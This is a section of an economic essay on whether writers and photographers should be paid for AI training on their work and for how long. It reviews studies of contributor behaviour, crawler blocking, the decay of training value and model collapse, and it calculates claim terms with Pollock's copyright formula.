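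In 2020 Unsplash, a large site for free stock photographs, released 25,000 images for training commercial AI. Peukert and four co-authors compared photographers whose work was in the set with photographers whose work was not. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Peukert reports that uploads then fell by roughly 20%. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, published by Esade, the Spanish business school where one of the co-authors works, gives about 40%. The gap between the two groups grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available, so a longer follow-up may explain part of the difference between these figures. Both figures apply only to photographers with images in the set, not to Unsplash as a whole.

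The affected photographers were also more likely to leave Unsplash. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, as did people with more images in the set. The affected photographers didn't upload more to Instagram, so they had not moved there, but they were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which forbids training on its images. If the upload counts leave out Unsplash+, some of the missing photographs may be behind its paywall.

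Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. This is still the most relevant image study for web text, because people post on Unsplash for free and seem to have responded to a use of their work that cost them no royalties.

Peukert compares this with three other studies, by Lin (2024), Huang et al. (2023), and Goldberg and Lam (2025). He finds it striking that such different studies report similar numbers, but the platforms did different things.

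| Study | What the platform did | What happened | What it could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert and co-authors | Released members' images for AI training | About 20% or 40% fewer uploads by those affected | Objection, or fear of future competition |
| Lin | Used members' work for training | 21% less new work; a comparison platform held steady | Objection, or fear of future competition |
| Huang and co-authors | Introduced an image generator | Less new work; more on a rival that banned AI | Objection, competition, or a move to the rival |
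| Goldberg and Lam | Allowed members to upload AI-made images | About 20% fewer images made without AI | Competition |

The platform in Goldberg and Lam's study changed what people could sell, a decision that had nothing to do with training. Weaker photographers left because they now competed with AI images, while buyers gained more variety and better quality. Paying photographers for training wouldn't have removed that competition. Huang and co-authors' result is hard to interpret because artists may have moved from one platform to the other, in which case the total supply of images may have barely changed. That leaves Peukert's and Lin's studies, in which the platform changed its use of people's work for training.

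### From photographs to text

There are several reasons not to take 20% as the loss of text from training. The Unsplash photographers could find out that their images were in a particular set of 25,000. A blogger rarely knows whether a model trained on her posts, and if it did, it also trained on nearly everyone else's. People may object less when nobody has singled them out, or more once they realise how much developers have taken. Comparing photographers inside and outside the set can't show which.

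The platform the photographers had chosen also supplied the images, which may have felt like a breach of trust, whereas developers collect most web text without the site's help. And stock photographs compete directly with generated images, while a personal essay or a post about a local bus route has no such direct competitor.

The closest parallel in text is Stack Overflow's 2024 agreement to supply its posts to OpenAI. Some users protested, according to Pang and colleagues, but the number of questions was already falling so fast that any further loss from the protest would be very hard to isolate. Reddit's deal with Google looks like a better test because posting there held up, but the deal covered both advice and hobby communities. If it had driven away a tenth of the posters in each, Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison of the two would have shown no change. Their study is good evidence that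 people still bring questions to Reddit, but it doesn't show whether some contributors have left in protest.

Protests can also be brief. In the summer of 2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting because Reddit had started charging for automated access to its data. For three months, the gap between the advice and hobby communities was about 40% wider than before ChatGPT, and then it narrowed. The dispute was only partly about AI, and the decision was made for members by moderators, who can close a community to everyone.

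Even a small number of objectors could matter, because a few people write most of the answers. On Stack Overflow, about 95% of active users posted fewer than ten times in the year before ChatGPT. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 users of question-and-answer sites and interviewed 11. They suspect that the most active members are the most likely to want strict rules on AI or reject it entirely, while occasional visitors would accept whatever happens to the sites. They recruited partly through Reddit and survey-exchange sites, so their sample can't show how common either view is. Still, a forum could plausibly lose much of its text even if most of its members stayed.

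### Sites that block crawlers

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to leave certain pages alone. The convention dates from 1994, and crawlers follow it voluntarily. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how creators and site owners have responded to AI training by restricting crawlers, changing their terms of service, adding paywalls, taking work down and using tools that corrupt models trained on their work. Restrictions on crawlers are especially common on news and finance sites.

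Many of these measures don't work well. Research that Hutiri and colleagues cite found that crawlers obey robots.txt less as its instructions get stricter, that many check the file only occasionally, and that some pose as crawlers with more permission. One large dataset for training image models contained hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices. The number of sites that block crawlers is therefore a poor measure of how much text developers lose. Developers who comply lose the most, because others scrape the text anyway.

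Blocking also changes the mix of text available for training. Peukert notes that opt-outs cover huge numbers of works but come from a few rightsholders, such as stock photography sites. If news publishers block crawlers and anonymous content farms do not, a developer that respects the blocks will train its models on less news and a larger share of filler. The quality of the training data could then fall much more than its volume.

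The site decides whether to block AI crawlers, and its contributors often have no say. A forum user can't lift the forum's block to help train models, or add one to keep her own posts out. Robots.txt also works by naming crawlers and pages, and it has no standard way to specify how the text may be used. A newspaper may want chatbots to link to today's story but not want its archive used for training. Several groups have proposed formats that would separate these uses, including a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which helps set the internet's technical rules.

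A robots.txt block doesn't stop people from reading a site, but a paywall keeps out readers who won't pay as well as crawlers. If the site would have been free without AI and charges only to protect its text, the value those readers lose is a deadweight loss. This loss results from leaving contributors without an enforceable training claim, and a model of copyright that counts only sales of copies would omit it.

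### Which losses could payment reverse?

Payment can't do much to stop people from asking a model instead of a forum. A programmer who gets an answer in ten seconds has no reason to post the question and wait an hour. A site could pay people to ask questions, but that would attract invented ones. Paying people to answer wouldn't bring back the questions, which are what Stack Overflow now lacks. AI developers still get some of the lost questions, because people type them into chatbots, but the public doesn't see them.

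Payment looks more useful for sites that depend on visits. If AI summaries cost a newspaper a tenth of its advertising income, a payment of the same size would let it keep the same reporters. But the traffic studies don't yet show an average loss. Payment should also reduce blocking, at least by large publishers, because most would presumably remove a block for the right price. Removing blocks would restore developers' access to existing text, which is valuable to them but doesn't in itself mean more writing.

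Payment's effect on objectors is harder to predict. Professionals on Unsplash reacted most, which suggests that money was part of their complaint. Unsplash+ paid photographers and banned AI training on their photos, so those who joined may have wanted the income, the ban or both. Payment would not bring back someone who objects to the training itself rather than the price.

Payment can also lead people to write less if it displaces their unpaid reasons for writing, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppose a retired plumber can answer a forum question about a leaking boiler in ten minutes. She values the time at $3 and the satisfaction of helping at $4, so she answers. The forum then starts paying her five cents a post for training rights. If that makes answering feel like badly paid work and halves her satisfaction to $2, she gets $2.05 for $3 of time and stops. The forum would have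 to pay her more than $1 a post to get the answers it used to get for free.

Peukert cites a review by Frey and Jegen (2001) as evidence for this effect. Most of the evidence comes from volunteering, civic duty and blood donation. As counterevidence, he cites a finding that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it, and the rise in opera composition after Italian states adopted copyright. Both effects probably occur, but in different people. Answering questions on a forum is more like volunteering than like composing an opera, so the risk is greater for forums than for newspapers or professional photographers. None of these studies tested payments for AI training, and the size of the effect on web writing is unknown.

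Another problem with larger payments is that, at $1 a post, people could profit by pasting in chatbot answers, which cost almost nothing to produce. People who used to ask questions on Stack Overflow already seem to post such answers for points alone. A developer who paid by the post to get more human text might mostly buy back its own model's output.

A payment that doesn't depend on individual posts would avoid both problems. It could go towards a forum's running costs or to all its long-standing members equally. But it would give nobody a direct reason to write another answer. If it encouraged people to write, it would do so by making the exchange seem fair. Pang and colleagues warn that platforms can break the reciprocity that keeps people contributing when they look for new income from their communities' work. A forum could test this cheaply before signing its next licensing deal by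 giving some members a share of the money, others only the right to keep their posts out of training, and the rest neither.

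## How fast does text lose its value for training AI?

The price a developer would pay for a forum's posts or a newspaper's archive depends on how much the text improves a model and how quickly that improvement shrinks as the text ages. This rate of decline corresponds to cultural decay in Pollock's formula. If text is nearly worthless to developers after three years, a training claim that lasts a century is worth little more than one that lasts three years. Both sides have good reason to fight over the length of the claim if text stays useful for decades.

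### How much a body of text adds

The cleanest test is to train the same model twice, with and without the text, and compare the results. Researchers can afford this for small models. The largest ones cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, so outsiders have to rely on natural experiments, as economists did when they used Napoleon's conquests to study the effect of copyright on opera.

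*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) studies Books3, a set of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer compiled to train language models. He took them from a pirate library that was especially active for a few years, and almost 14% of the books date from 2013 and 2014. Jia and Nagaraj chose 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each book they picked up to 100 short passages containing a single name, hid the name and asked several models to supply it. In one passage, from a children's fantasy novel, the missing name is Grover. No model averaged more than 17% correct, and people who try similar passages get none right.

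Books in Books3 might be better known than other books, which would give models more chances to learn about them elsewhere. To avoid this bias, Jia and Nagaraj used only the differences in Books3 coverage that came from a book's year of publication. They estimate that being in Books3 raised accuracy by 23% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, by 7% to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and not at all for a much smaller Llama. The gains were larger for less popular books, presumably because models can learn a good deal about famous books from reviews, summaries and quotations.

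The percentages sound larger than they are, since 23% for GPT-3.5 means fewer than three extra names per hundred passages. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* (2025), Sag argues that the result is an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. His criticism of the definition is fair, because people don't pay for chatbots to fill in missing names, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test relatively narrow.

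The method overstates the effect of Books3 because books from 2022, which are rare in Books3, came out after GPT-3.5's training text ends, so the model would do badly on them in any case. It may also understate the effect, because the full text of every book in the sample came from LibGen, another pirate library. A developer that trained on LibGen directly would have used the comparison books too.

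Opt-outs give a closer estimate of what developers would lose if contributors could refuse. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without pages from sites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away by January 2025. The difference in performance, which they call the data compliance gap, was close to zero on general knowledge, but in biomedicine the models did worse without content from the major publishers. This fits the finding about unpopular books, since thousands of pages explain what an enzyme is but a particular trial result may appear in only one journal.

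These are small models, though, and Jia and Nagaraj found no effect in the smallest model they tested. If only larger models can retain rare material, the gap could be wider for models in common use. The number of sites that block crawlers may also have changed since January 2025.

A stricter test uses only text that is out of copyright or whose authors have licensed it for reuse. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text, including research papers, computer code, old books and encyclopedias, and trained two models of 7 billion parameters on it. Both performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing. The Common Pile models did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably in part because hobby sites and personal blogs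 rarely carry an open licence.

So a developer can build a decent model without asking anyone's permission, but it's unclear whether it could build one of the best. Kandpal and colleagues trained models on one and two trillion tokens, while Meta used more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. No public experiment has compared licensed and unlicensed text at the scale of the leading models of 2026.

The results also suggest that adding up what a developer would lose if each site withdrew separately would greatly understate what all the sites' text is worth together. If one plumbing forum withdraws, a model can still learn about boilers from the others, but it can't if they all withdraw.

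### How quickly the value falls

News is the usual example of fast decay. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran an experiment for more than 20 weeks on the home page of a large German news site. Some visitors saw articles in an editor's order. For others, an algorithm could replace the fourth article with one that suited their past clicks, which raised clicks by about 4% on average. In the first six days of January 2018, a programming error stopped the algorithm from loading new personal data, so it relied on December's clicks. During those days, visitors clicked 11% less than they did on the editor's choice. According to Peukert, the benefit of personal data fell to zero after a day and a half without new clicks.

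That figure is very weak evidence about training a language model, because the test measured how fast readers' clicks lost value and didn't include the articles. A reader's clicks on Tuesday help to predict what they will want on Wednesday, but a language model can learn as much from Tuesday's article a month later. Even the clicks kept some value, since the algorithm's performance fell less for people with a long record of visits.

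The closest thing to a measured decay rate for training text comes from a study of Reddit posts. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on posts from one month and tested how well they predicted posts from another. They then calculated how much text from the test month would have given the same accuracy. For example, if a model trained on 50 million words from 2012 predicts posts from 2015 as well as a model trained on 40 million words from 2015, the old text has kept 80% of its value.

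Valavi and colleagues fitted a constant rate of loss to each topic and reported its half-life, the time the text takes to lose half its value. The other columns in this table follow from those half-lives.

| Reddit posts about | Half-life | Loss per year | Left after 2 years | Left after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 169 years | 0.4% | 99% | 94% |
| Relationships | 67 years | 1% | 98% | 86% |
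| Technology | 12.8 years | 5% | 90% | 44% |
| All topics | 8.2 years | 8% | 84% | 28% |
| Politics | 4.6 years | 14% | 74% | 10% |
| World news | 3.0 years | 21% | 63% | 3% |

The order is what one would expect. People describe a bad boyfriend in much the same words as they did ten years ago, but the word after "download Windows" has changed from "XP" to "10". The overall loss of 8% a year is within the range Pollock used for books and music. Even posts about world news keep most of their value for two years, far longer than a day and a half.

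A constant rate misses some sudden changes. Political posts from 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as the next presidential election changed what people argued about. Posts about hockey rose and fell in value with the season. The monthly data run only from 2012 to 2018, so the 169-year half-life for history extrapolates a nearly flat line far beyond the evidence. The last column of the table has the same problem for every topic.

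The models in this study had 45 million parameters and trained on at most 40 million words, a tiny amount by current standards. Text may lose its value faster with more training data. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi and colleagues, 2022) proves, for a simplified learning problem, that old data loses a larger share of its value as the dataset grows. The first million words of old posts mostly teach spelling, grammar and how people argue, which have hardly changed, while later millions teach names, products and events, which have changed. So even an unlimited supply of old posts is worth only a limited number of new ones, because posts from 2012 can't teach a model what happened in 2016. The paper concludes that ordinary discounting, in which value falls with age alone, is the wrong way to describe the loss.

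Experiments with larger models give this some support. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected in different years. The models did worse on tests written several years before or after their training text, and the drop was greater for larger models. Extra training on examples like those in the test did not fix this.

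The mismatch hurts in both directions, which matters for the value of old text. Valavi and colleagues measure how well old posts predict new ones, but people also ask chatbots about the past. A news report from 2012 is an excellent source on that year, even though it does little to predict this year's headlines. The Reddit rates therefore probably overstate how fast news loses its value to a developer who wants a model that can answer questions about any year.

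The Reddit results may also overstate how fast text loses value because each model trained on only old text or only new text, while a developer can use both. The value of old text to a developer depends on how much it adds to a collection that already includes new text, which Valavi and colleagues did not measure on real text. In their theory, old text can make a model worse if it outweighs recent text. They suggest giving old text less weight, which usually works better than deleting it.

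### Text that should age slowly

Nobody seems to have published a decay rate for novels, mathematics or manuals, or for any kind of text in a model as large as today's leading ones. The claims below about slow decay therefore rest on reasoning, with only weak evidence to support them.

Mathematics should age slowest, because a correct proof stays correct and a calculus textbook from 1995 explains the subject as well as a new one. Novels probably last too, if a developer uses them to teach a model how people talk, feel and tell stories. The near-constant value of Reddit's posts about relationships is some evidence for this, though a novel is a very different kind of text. Manuals could age slowly or quickly, depending on the product. Instructions for a boiler stay useful as long as people have that boiler, while software instructions can be wrong after the next update.

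Citations give a rough measure of how fast scientific papers lose value. Peukert cites research showing that the median half-life of citations in many fields is five to ten years. But researchers also stop citing a paper when its result has reached the textbooks, so citations can fall while the knowledge remains just as useful.

Peukert assumes that the text used to train language models has a half-life of three to five years. In his welfare model, text loses 1.5% of its value a month, or about 17% a year, twice the average rate for Reddit. He attributes the half-life to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) and says that models trained on text up to 2019 were still useful for general tasks in 2025. That would show that the text kept some value after six years, but it would not establish a half-life of three to five years.

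Cheng and colleagues took monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and checked which version each model predicted best. They did not measure how fast text loses its training value. Some models best predicted much older versions than their developers' stated cutoff dates implied. RedPajama's training text included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model trained on it best predicted the 2019 versions. New crawls of the web pick up many old copies of the same pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly.

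This gives some indication of how developers treat old text, but not of what it is worth. They keep most of it, and it can outweigh newer versions of the same page. Developers also reuse it each time they train a new model from scratch, so a forum post from 2011 may have gone into a dozen generations of models. But storing text costs little, so old text would stay in the collection even if it added very little.

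Licensing deals could provide more evidence, because a buyer who expects text to go stale should pay for a steady supply. According to Jia and Nagaraj, Google reportedly pays Reddit by the year, while the academic publisher Wiley sold one-time access to papers it had already published. This fits the idea that forum posts lose value faster than research. But Google may be paying mostly for new posts to show in search results, and Wiley's buyer has less reason to pay again because it keeps what its models learned.

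Peukert says the decay rate is hard to estimate and suggests that regulators collect evidence from developers on how often they retrain and how much performance depends on recent text. Developers could answer much of the question with a few training runs, each leaving out a different year of text. Some have probably done this already and kept the results private.

### Whether developers still need new human text

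If developers can generate their own training text, they may not need human writers to replace text that loses value quickly. Peukert doubts this, arguing that models can only recombine what they have already seen and that training on their output can lead to model collapse. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, likewise assume that only human work can improve an AI system, but they say the main results of their economic model hold as long as human work is more useful than AI output.

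The best-known evidence for collapse is an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. Unusual material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

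In that experiment, each generation of text replaced the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead kept the original human text and added each new generation to it, and performance no longer got steadily worse. Developers are in the second position, since the web text of 2020 will still be available. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, count eight meanings of "model collapse" in the research and argue that the catastrophic ones depend on unrealistic conditions.

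Synthetic data remains a concern. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple statistical model that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop further data from helping. The proof assumes that the synthetic data has lasting errors that training cannot filter out. That assumption fits a web slowly filling with unlabelled chatbot text better than it fits synthetic text that a developer makes and checks itself. The result gives developers a reason to value text from before 2022, which they can be fairly sure people wrote.

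Much synthetic text also starts from human text. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite ordinary web pages in cleaner styles, such as questions and answers. A new model trained on both the originals and the rewrites learned about three times as fast as one trained on the originals alone. Because rewriting gets more out of each human page, it could reduce the need for new pages and make the old ones more valuable. It would also make it much harder for contributors to show that a developer had used their posts.

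Reinforcement learning goes further, because it needs no example answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one version of its model this way, with no human-written solutions at this stage (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That version's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Peukert's claim that models can only recombine what they have seen does not hold here, because an answer that passes the check can be one that nobody has written before.

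Reinforcement learning replaced some of the flow of new text, chiefly the worked solutions that people would otherwise have written. It did not replace the stock of existing text, because the model still had to learn language and basic mathematics from trillions of words. Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. These are also the subjects where Stack Overflow lost its questions, so the flow of new text has fallen most in the subjects where AI developers can best manage without it.

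Someone has to find out and write down that a town has changed its parking rules, that a new boiler shows a certain fault code when the filter is blocked, or what it was like to take a medicine for a year, because a checker can't supply this information. But a developer doesn't necessarily have to train on the resulting text. For news and practical facts, which can change from one month to the next, new human text may be worth more for retrieval than for training.

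## Should contributors have a claim against training, and for how long?

Some text stays useful to developers for decades, so the law could let its writers collect payment for that long. Whether it should depends on the reason for paying them. Pollock treats copyright as a way to get people to create more. If a training claim has the same purpose, when a text was written matters as much as its quality.

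### Paying for text that already exists

The case for paying only for new text has five steps.

1. A training claim should exist only if it leads people to write text that they would not write otherwise.
2. People decide whether to write by looking ahead to what they will gain.
3. Whatever developers pay today, nobody can go back and write another post in 2011.
4. Payment has a cost, since developers pass some of it on to users in higher prices and some users then go without.
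5. So a payment for a post from 2011 costs the public something and brings it nothing new, while the promise of a payment for a post in 2028 may bring it another post.

Peukert argues that paying for existing works to train AI doesn't change how many of them there are, and that policy should aim to keep people making new ones. The seventeen economists used much the same reasoning against longer copyright for old films.

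The stock of old posts available for training is less fixed than this suggests, because sites can block crawlers and payment may persuade them to reopen. Developers therefore have a reason to buy access, as some already do. But this is little reason to give every contributor a legal claim on old posts, because the site controls access and receives the payment.

Peukert also raises the possibility that income from old works funds new ones. A novelist may live on the royalties from one book while writing the next, and a bank is unlikely to lend her money against a novel she hasn't started. But paying for old text is an expensive way to fund new text. Suppose a forum has had the same number of posts every year for 15 years, and a developer pays $15,000, divided equally among the posts. This year's posts earn $1,000. The other $14,000 leads to new writing only if the earlier posters are still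 writing and need the money to continue, and some of them have left the forum or died.

The harder problem is that a post from 2028 will be part of the existing stock in 2029, when the case against paying for it will be as strong as the case against paying for a post from 2011. A government that accepted this argument every year would never pay anyone, and writers can foresee that. Pollock describes a similar problem in his 2007 draft. A government that sets the level of copyright protection today would prefer a different level later, so the ability to commit is extremely valuable.

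Some evidence suggests that people judge their prospects by what happened to their earlier work. The photographs that Unsplash released for AI training were already on the site. Under a strict stock-and-flow argument, releasing them should not have affected new uploads, yet the photographers uploaded less. Fear of competing with generated images could explain part of the fall, but the release of old work still reduced the supply of new work.

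This supports setting a date in advance and keeping to it, so that contributors have a claim for text published after it but not for earlier text. A blogger who wrote in 2011 would have no claim, but she could not have been counting on money from AI training. Writers might still distrust the promise of payment after seeing developers take so much for free. Paying for some older text might win back their trust, but nobody has tested how much trust a given sum would restore.

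### The best term for a training claim

Pollock's formula can give a rough length for a claim on text not yet written. The terms in the table below are new calculations with that formula, not his results. They use his default values except where a row or column lists a different value.

| | Right to refuse (α = 0.125) | Right to payment only (α = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Pollock's defaults | 15 years | 45 years |
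| Writers barely respond to money (s = 0.1) | 1 year | 11 years |
| Text loses half its value each year | Just under 2 years | 33 years |
| Both | 0 | A few months |

The columns differ only in α, the share of a work's value that the claim destroys while it lasts. A contributor who can refuse may ask for more than a developer will pay, or turn down any price, and the public then loses the value the text would have added. The left column uses Pollock's figure for that loss, an eighth. If contributors have a right to payment but no veto, every developer can use every text for a set fee, so little use should be lost. The right column assumes a 2% loss, from people who stop using AI when the fee raises its price. Nobody has measured this loss, and a high fee would make it larger.

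With a supply elasticity of 0.1 instead of 1, an extra year of protection leads to a tenth as many new works, so θ, the loss side of the formula, rises from 0.969 to 9.69. The gain from another year falls from 10.3 at a one-year term to 6.8 at a two-year term, which is below θ, so lawmakers should set the term at about one year.

If text loses half its value each year, a new work is worth only twice its first-year value over its whole life, against 21 times in Pollock's version, so encouraging new works does less good. The gain is 1.16 at one year and 0.94 at two, falling below the loss of 0.969 just before the second year ends. With both changes together, the gain is only a fifth of the loss by the end of the year of publication, so no later year is worth adding.

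The long terms in the right column give contributors little more than much shorter terms would. At Pollock's defaults, 83% of the discounted revenue from a 45-year payment right arrives within the first 15 years. For text that loses half its value each year, 99% of the revenue from a 33-year right arrives within five. When a claim does little harm, the formula extends it even for very small gains, so the exact end date matters little. A cautious legislature could choose 15 years for a payment right and give up little, and the shorter term would be safer if the true loss turned out to be more than 2%.

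### Four kinds of text

Pollock's defaults fit a novelist best, because she needs money to finish a book and her work sells for years. The formula gives her a 15-year right to refuse training and a 45-year right to payment. Her ordinary copyright would still cover printed copies. Extending the payment right from 15 to 45 years would raise her training income by 21%. Novels may lose their training value more slowly than Pollock's 5% a year, though nobody has published a rate. At 2%, the right to refuse should last about 25 years.

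A news article probably belongs between the first and third rows. Losing half its value each year would be faster than anything Valavi and colleagues measured. The Reddit posts about world news in their study took three years to lose half their value, and at that rate the best term for a right to refuse is about five years. Reporters' salaries depend on revenue, so a supply elasticity near 1 is more believable for news than for unpaid writing. A term of two to five years therefore seems reasonable for news. The European right for press publishers lasts two years, which is at the bottom of that range.

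The second row applies to forum answers, and even 0.1 may overstate how much people respond to royalties they have never received. A claim on a forum answer should be short because the money has so little effect on whether anyone writes one. Age is not a reason to shorten it, since Reddit posts about technology lost about 5% of their value a year, the same as Pollock's default. Even the 11 years in the right column would add little incentive, because Sag puts the marginal contribution of any single book or social media post at approximately zero, so the payments would be close to nothing. A training claim for forum users would therefore do very little to produce more answers.

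An encyclopedia entry could belong in either of the first two rows. Wikipedia's editors work unpaid, so the formula would give them a term of about a year, but they gave up the right to refuse when they published under a public licence. That licence requires credit, which a payment claim of any length would not provide. An encyclopedia that pays its writers is more like a publisher of slow-selling books, and if its entries lose 2% of their value a year, the best term for a right to refuse is again about 25 years.

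### Does the formula suit training?

Pollock built his formula for sales of copies and left out reuse. Training is closer to reuse, because a developer makes something new from existing text. A claim against training could make AI worse for everyone who uses it, including people who would never have read the original. If this doubled the loss from an eighth of a text's value to a quarter, the best term would fall from 15 years to about eight.

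A single value of α also suits training poorly, because the loss depends on who refuses. Losing one blogger hardly affects a developer, but losing the major scientific publishers has a noticeable effect, as Fan and colleagues found, and the loss would be enormous if everyone refused. Peukert compares a set of 12.4 million public-domain images with a web-wide collection of 5 billion. On those figures, developers who had to wait for copyright to end would have about one image in 400. So the law could let individuals refuse with little loss to the public, as long as most of them don't.

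Pollock's result that a new medium needs more protection in its early years doesn't justify a longer training claim. AI training is a new use, but developers already had the web to train on when they began, so there was no early shortage of works that a longer claim would have helped to fill. AI also makes text cheaper to write, which in Pollock's model usually lowers the best level of protection.

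### When AI competes with a whole genre

A longer claim would do little about the market dilution that Judge Chhabria described. If AI-generated romance novels take sales from romance writers, extending the claim on each novel doesn't help them, because the developer doesn't need any particular novel.

*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) shows why individual rights can pay creators too little even if negotiating costs nothing. Creators' works resemble one another, so a person who sells her own work also sells part of what other people know. Suppose two plumbing forums cover the same repairs. Either would be worth $100 to a developer, and the two together would be worth $110. If each forum expects the other to sell, it can't get more than $10, because that is all it adds. The two would receive at most $20 for text worth $110. Competing developers might each pay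 the $20, but none would pay either forum more than it adds. Extending the claims from 15 years to 100 would give each forum more payments, but each payment would still be too small.

In the model, the AI developer also pays more for typical work than for original work, because it combines many works to find the best answer to a question. Creators respond by making their work more alike. This result assumes that each work is a more or less accurate estimate of one right answer. That is reasonable for a forum post about a boiler but odd for a novel, so the penalty for originality is less convincing for fiction. Farboodi and colleagues also present parts of their analysis as preliminary. As a remedy, they propose an intermediary that sells many creators' work together. In the plumbing example, it could ask for most of the $110.

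A different approach would give a writer a claim only over what AI could not have produced without her. Liang and Lu (2026) propose this test in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* and study how its results change as more works appear. In a much simplified version, each novel is a point on a line, and AI can write anything between the lowest point and the highest. If novels exist at 1, 3, 5 and 9, AI can write everything from 1 to 9. Without the novel at 9 it could write only from 1 to 5, so any output between 5 and 9 depends on that novel's author. Outputs between 1 and 3 depend on the author at 1, and those between 3 and 5 do not depend on any single author. If someone then publishes a novel at 8, the author at 9 keeps a claim only over outputs between 8 and 9.

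Liang and Lu prove that if extremely original works are rare enough, the share of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. If such works appear more often, some dependence can last indefinitely. A claim based on this dependence would need no fixed term, because it would end when other people's work made the writer replaceable. A forum answer might never qualify, while a novelist with no close imitators could keep a claim for life. But applying the test to a real model would require working out what it could have produced without each book, which is hardly practical for millions of books. The test also wouldn't help the romance writers, because a model can flood their market without depending on any one of them.

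### When training income is a small part of earnings

Pollock's supply elasticity describes how creators respond to a change in their total expected revenue, and training may provide only a small share of that revenue. In the example country that publishes 1,000 works a year, extending full copyright from 15 to 16 years adds 25 works a year. If training provides 2% of creators' revenue, extending only the training claim by the same year adds half a work a year.

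This doesn't necessarily change the best term. If training also accounts for 2% of a work's value to the public, the loss and the gain from another year shrink in the same proportion, and the best term is still 15 years. But if training supplies 2% of earnings and 4% of value, the loss doubles relative to the gain, and the best term falls to about nine years. The second case seems more likely, since users appear to get far more from AI than developers take in. Peukert cites a 2025 estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion a year from AI while the industry's revenue was $7 billion, and that revenue limits what developers can pay contributors over the long run.

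The share could also grow, partly because of the payments. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI content trained on it, as some stock photograph sites do. It has two creators, one better than the other, and each will leave with her training data if she can't cover her costs. When the platform doesn't pay for training, it has to set the price of human work so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. When it must share AI revenue and let creators opt out, the weaker creator's payment covers her costs. The platform then raises the price of human work, and customers switch to AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before, so she sells nothing.

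She is still better off in the model, because she earns more from AI revenue than she did from sales. But all her income now comes from training, so the length of her training claim matters to her as much as the length of copyright used to.

The result assumes that one company sets both prices and that creators can withdraw their data. A novelist's publisher doesn't also sell the chatbot trained on her books, and a blogger who quits can't remove posts that developers have already copied. The model therefore fits a site that hosts writers and sells its own AI text much better than it fits the open web.

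### What form the claim could take

| Form | What a contributor can do | Main drawback | Length that fits the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuse training, or name a price | Developers must find and bargain with everyone | 15 years for paid writing, one or less for unpaid |
| Right to payment | Collect a set fee but not refuse | Someone has to set the fee and share it out | 15 years collects most of the money |
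| Embargo | Refuse for a short time after publication | Models know less about recent events | Two to five years |
| Registered claim | Refuse or collect, after registering | People who don't register get nothing | Short, with paid renewals |
| Learnright | License training under a separate right | The same as for a veto | Lawmakers could choose any |

Rightsholders who can easily choose between a veto and payment mostly choose payment. YouTube's Content ID system finds videos that use someone else's music or film and lets the owner either block the video or collect money from it. Peukert reports that by 2021 the system had handled hundreds of millions of claims, and that more than 90% ended in payment. But the remaining claims still cover a very large number of videos, and the owners are often companies. Someone who objects to AI may care about the veto far more than a record label does.

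A payment right with an opt-out for individuals would serve both groups. Sag describes a 2024 proposal by Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun that combines a simple opt-out with a levy on AI companies. Sag doubts that any such scheme can work at the scale of the internet. The opt-out looks easier to run than the levy, because a developer can exclude a page without knowing what it is worth. Developers would lose much more training data if large publishers also opted out, so lawmakers might reasonably limit the opt-out to individuals.

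An embargo would let contributors refuse training on their text, or sell early access to it, for a fixed period after publication. Afterwards, anyone could train on it. Peukert mentions temporary embargo windows only as a way to reconcile free access for researchers with later payments to creators. How much an embargo is worth depends on how fast the text loses training value. Discounting future money at 6% a year, a two-year embargo would cover 78% of the training value of text that loses half its value each year. It would cover 44% for text with the three-year half-life of Reddit's world news posts, and only 19% for a book that loses 5% of its value a year. An embargo therefore suits news far better than novels. Under a two-year embargo, models would contain little information about the last two years unless developers bought licences, though retrieval could fill some of the gap.

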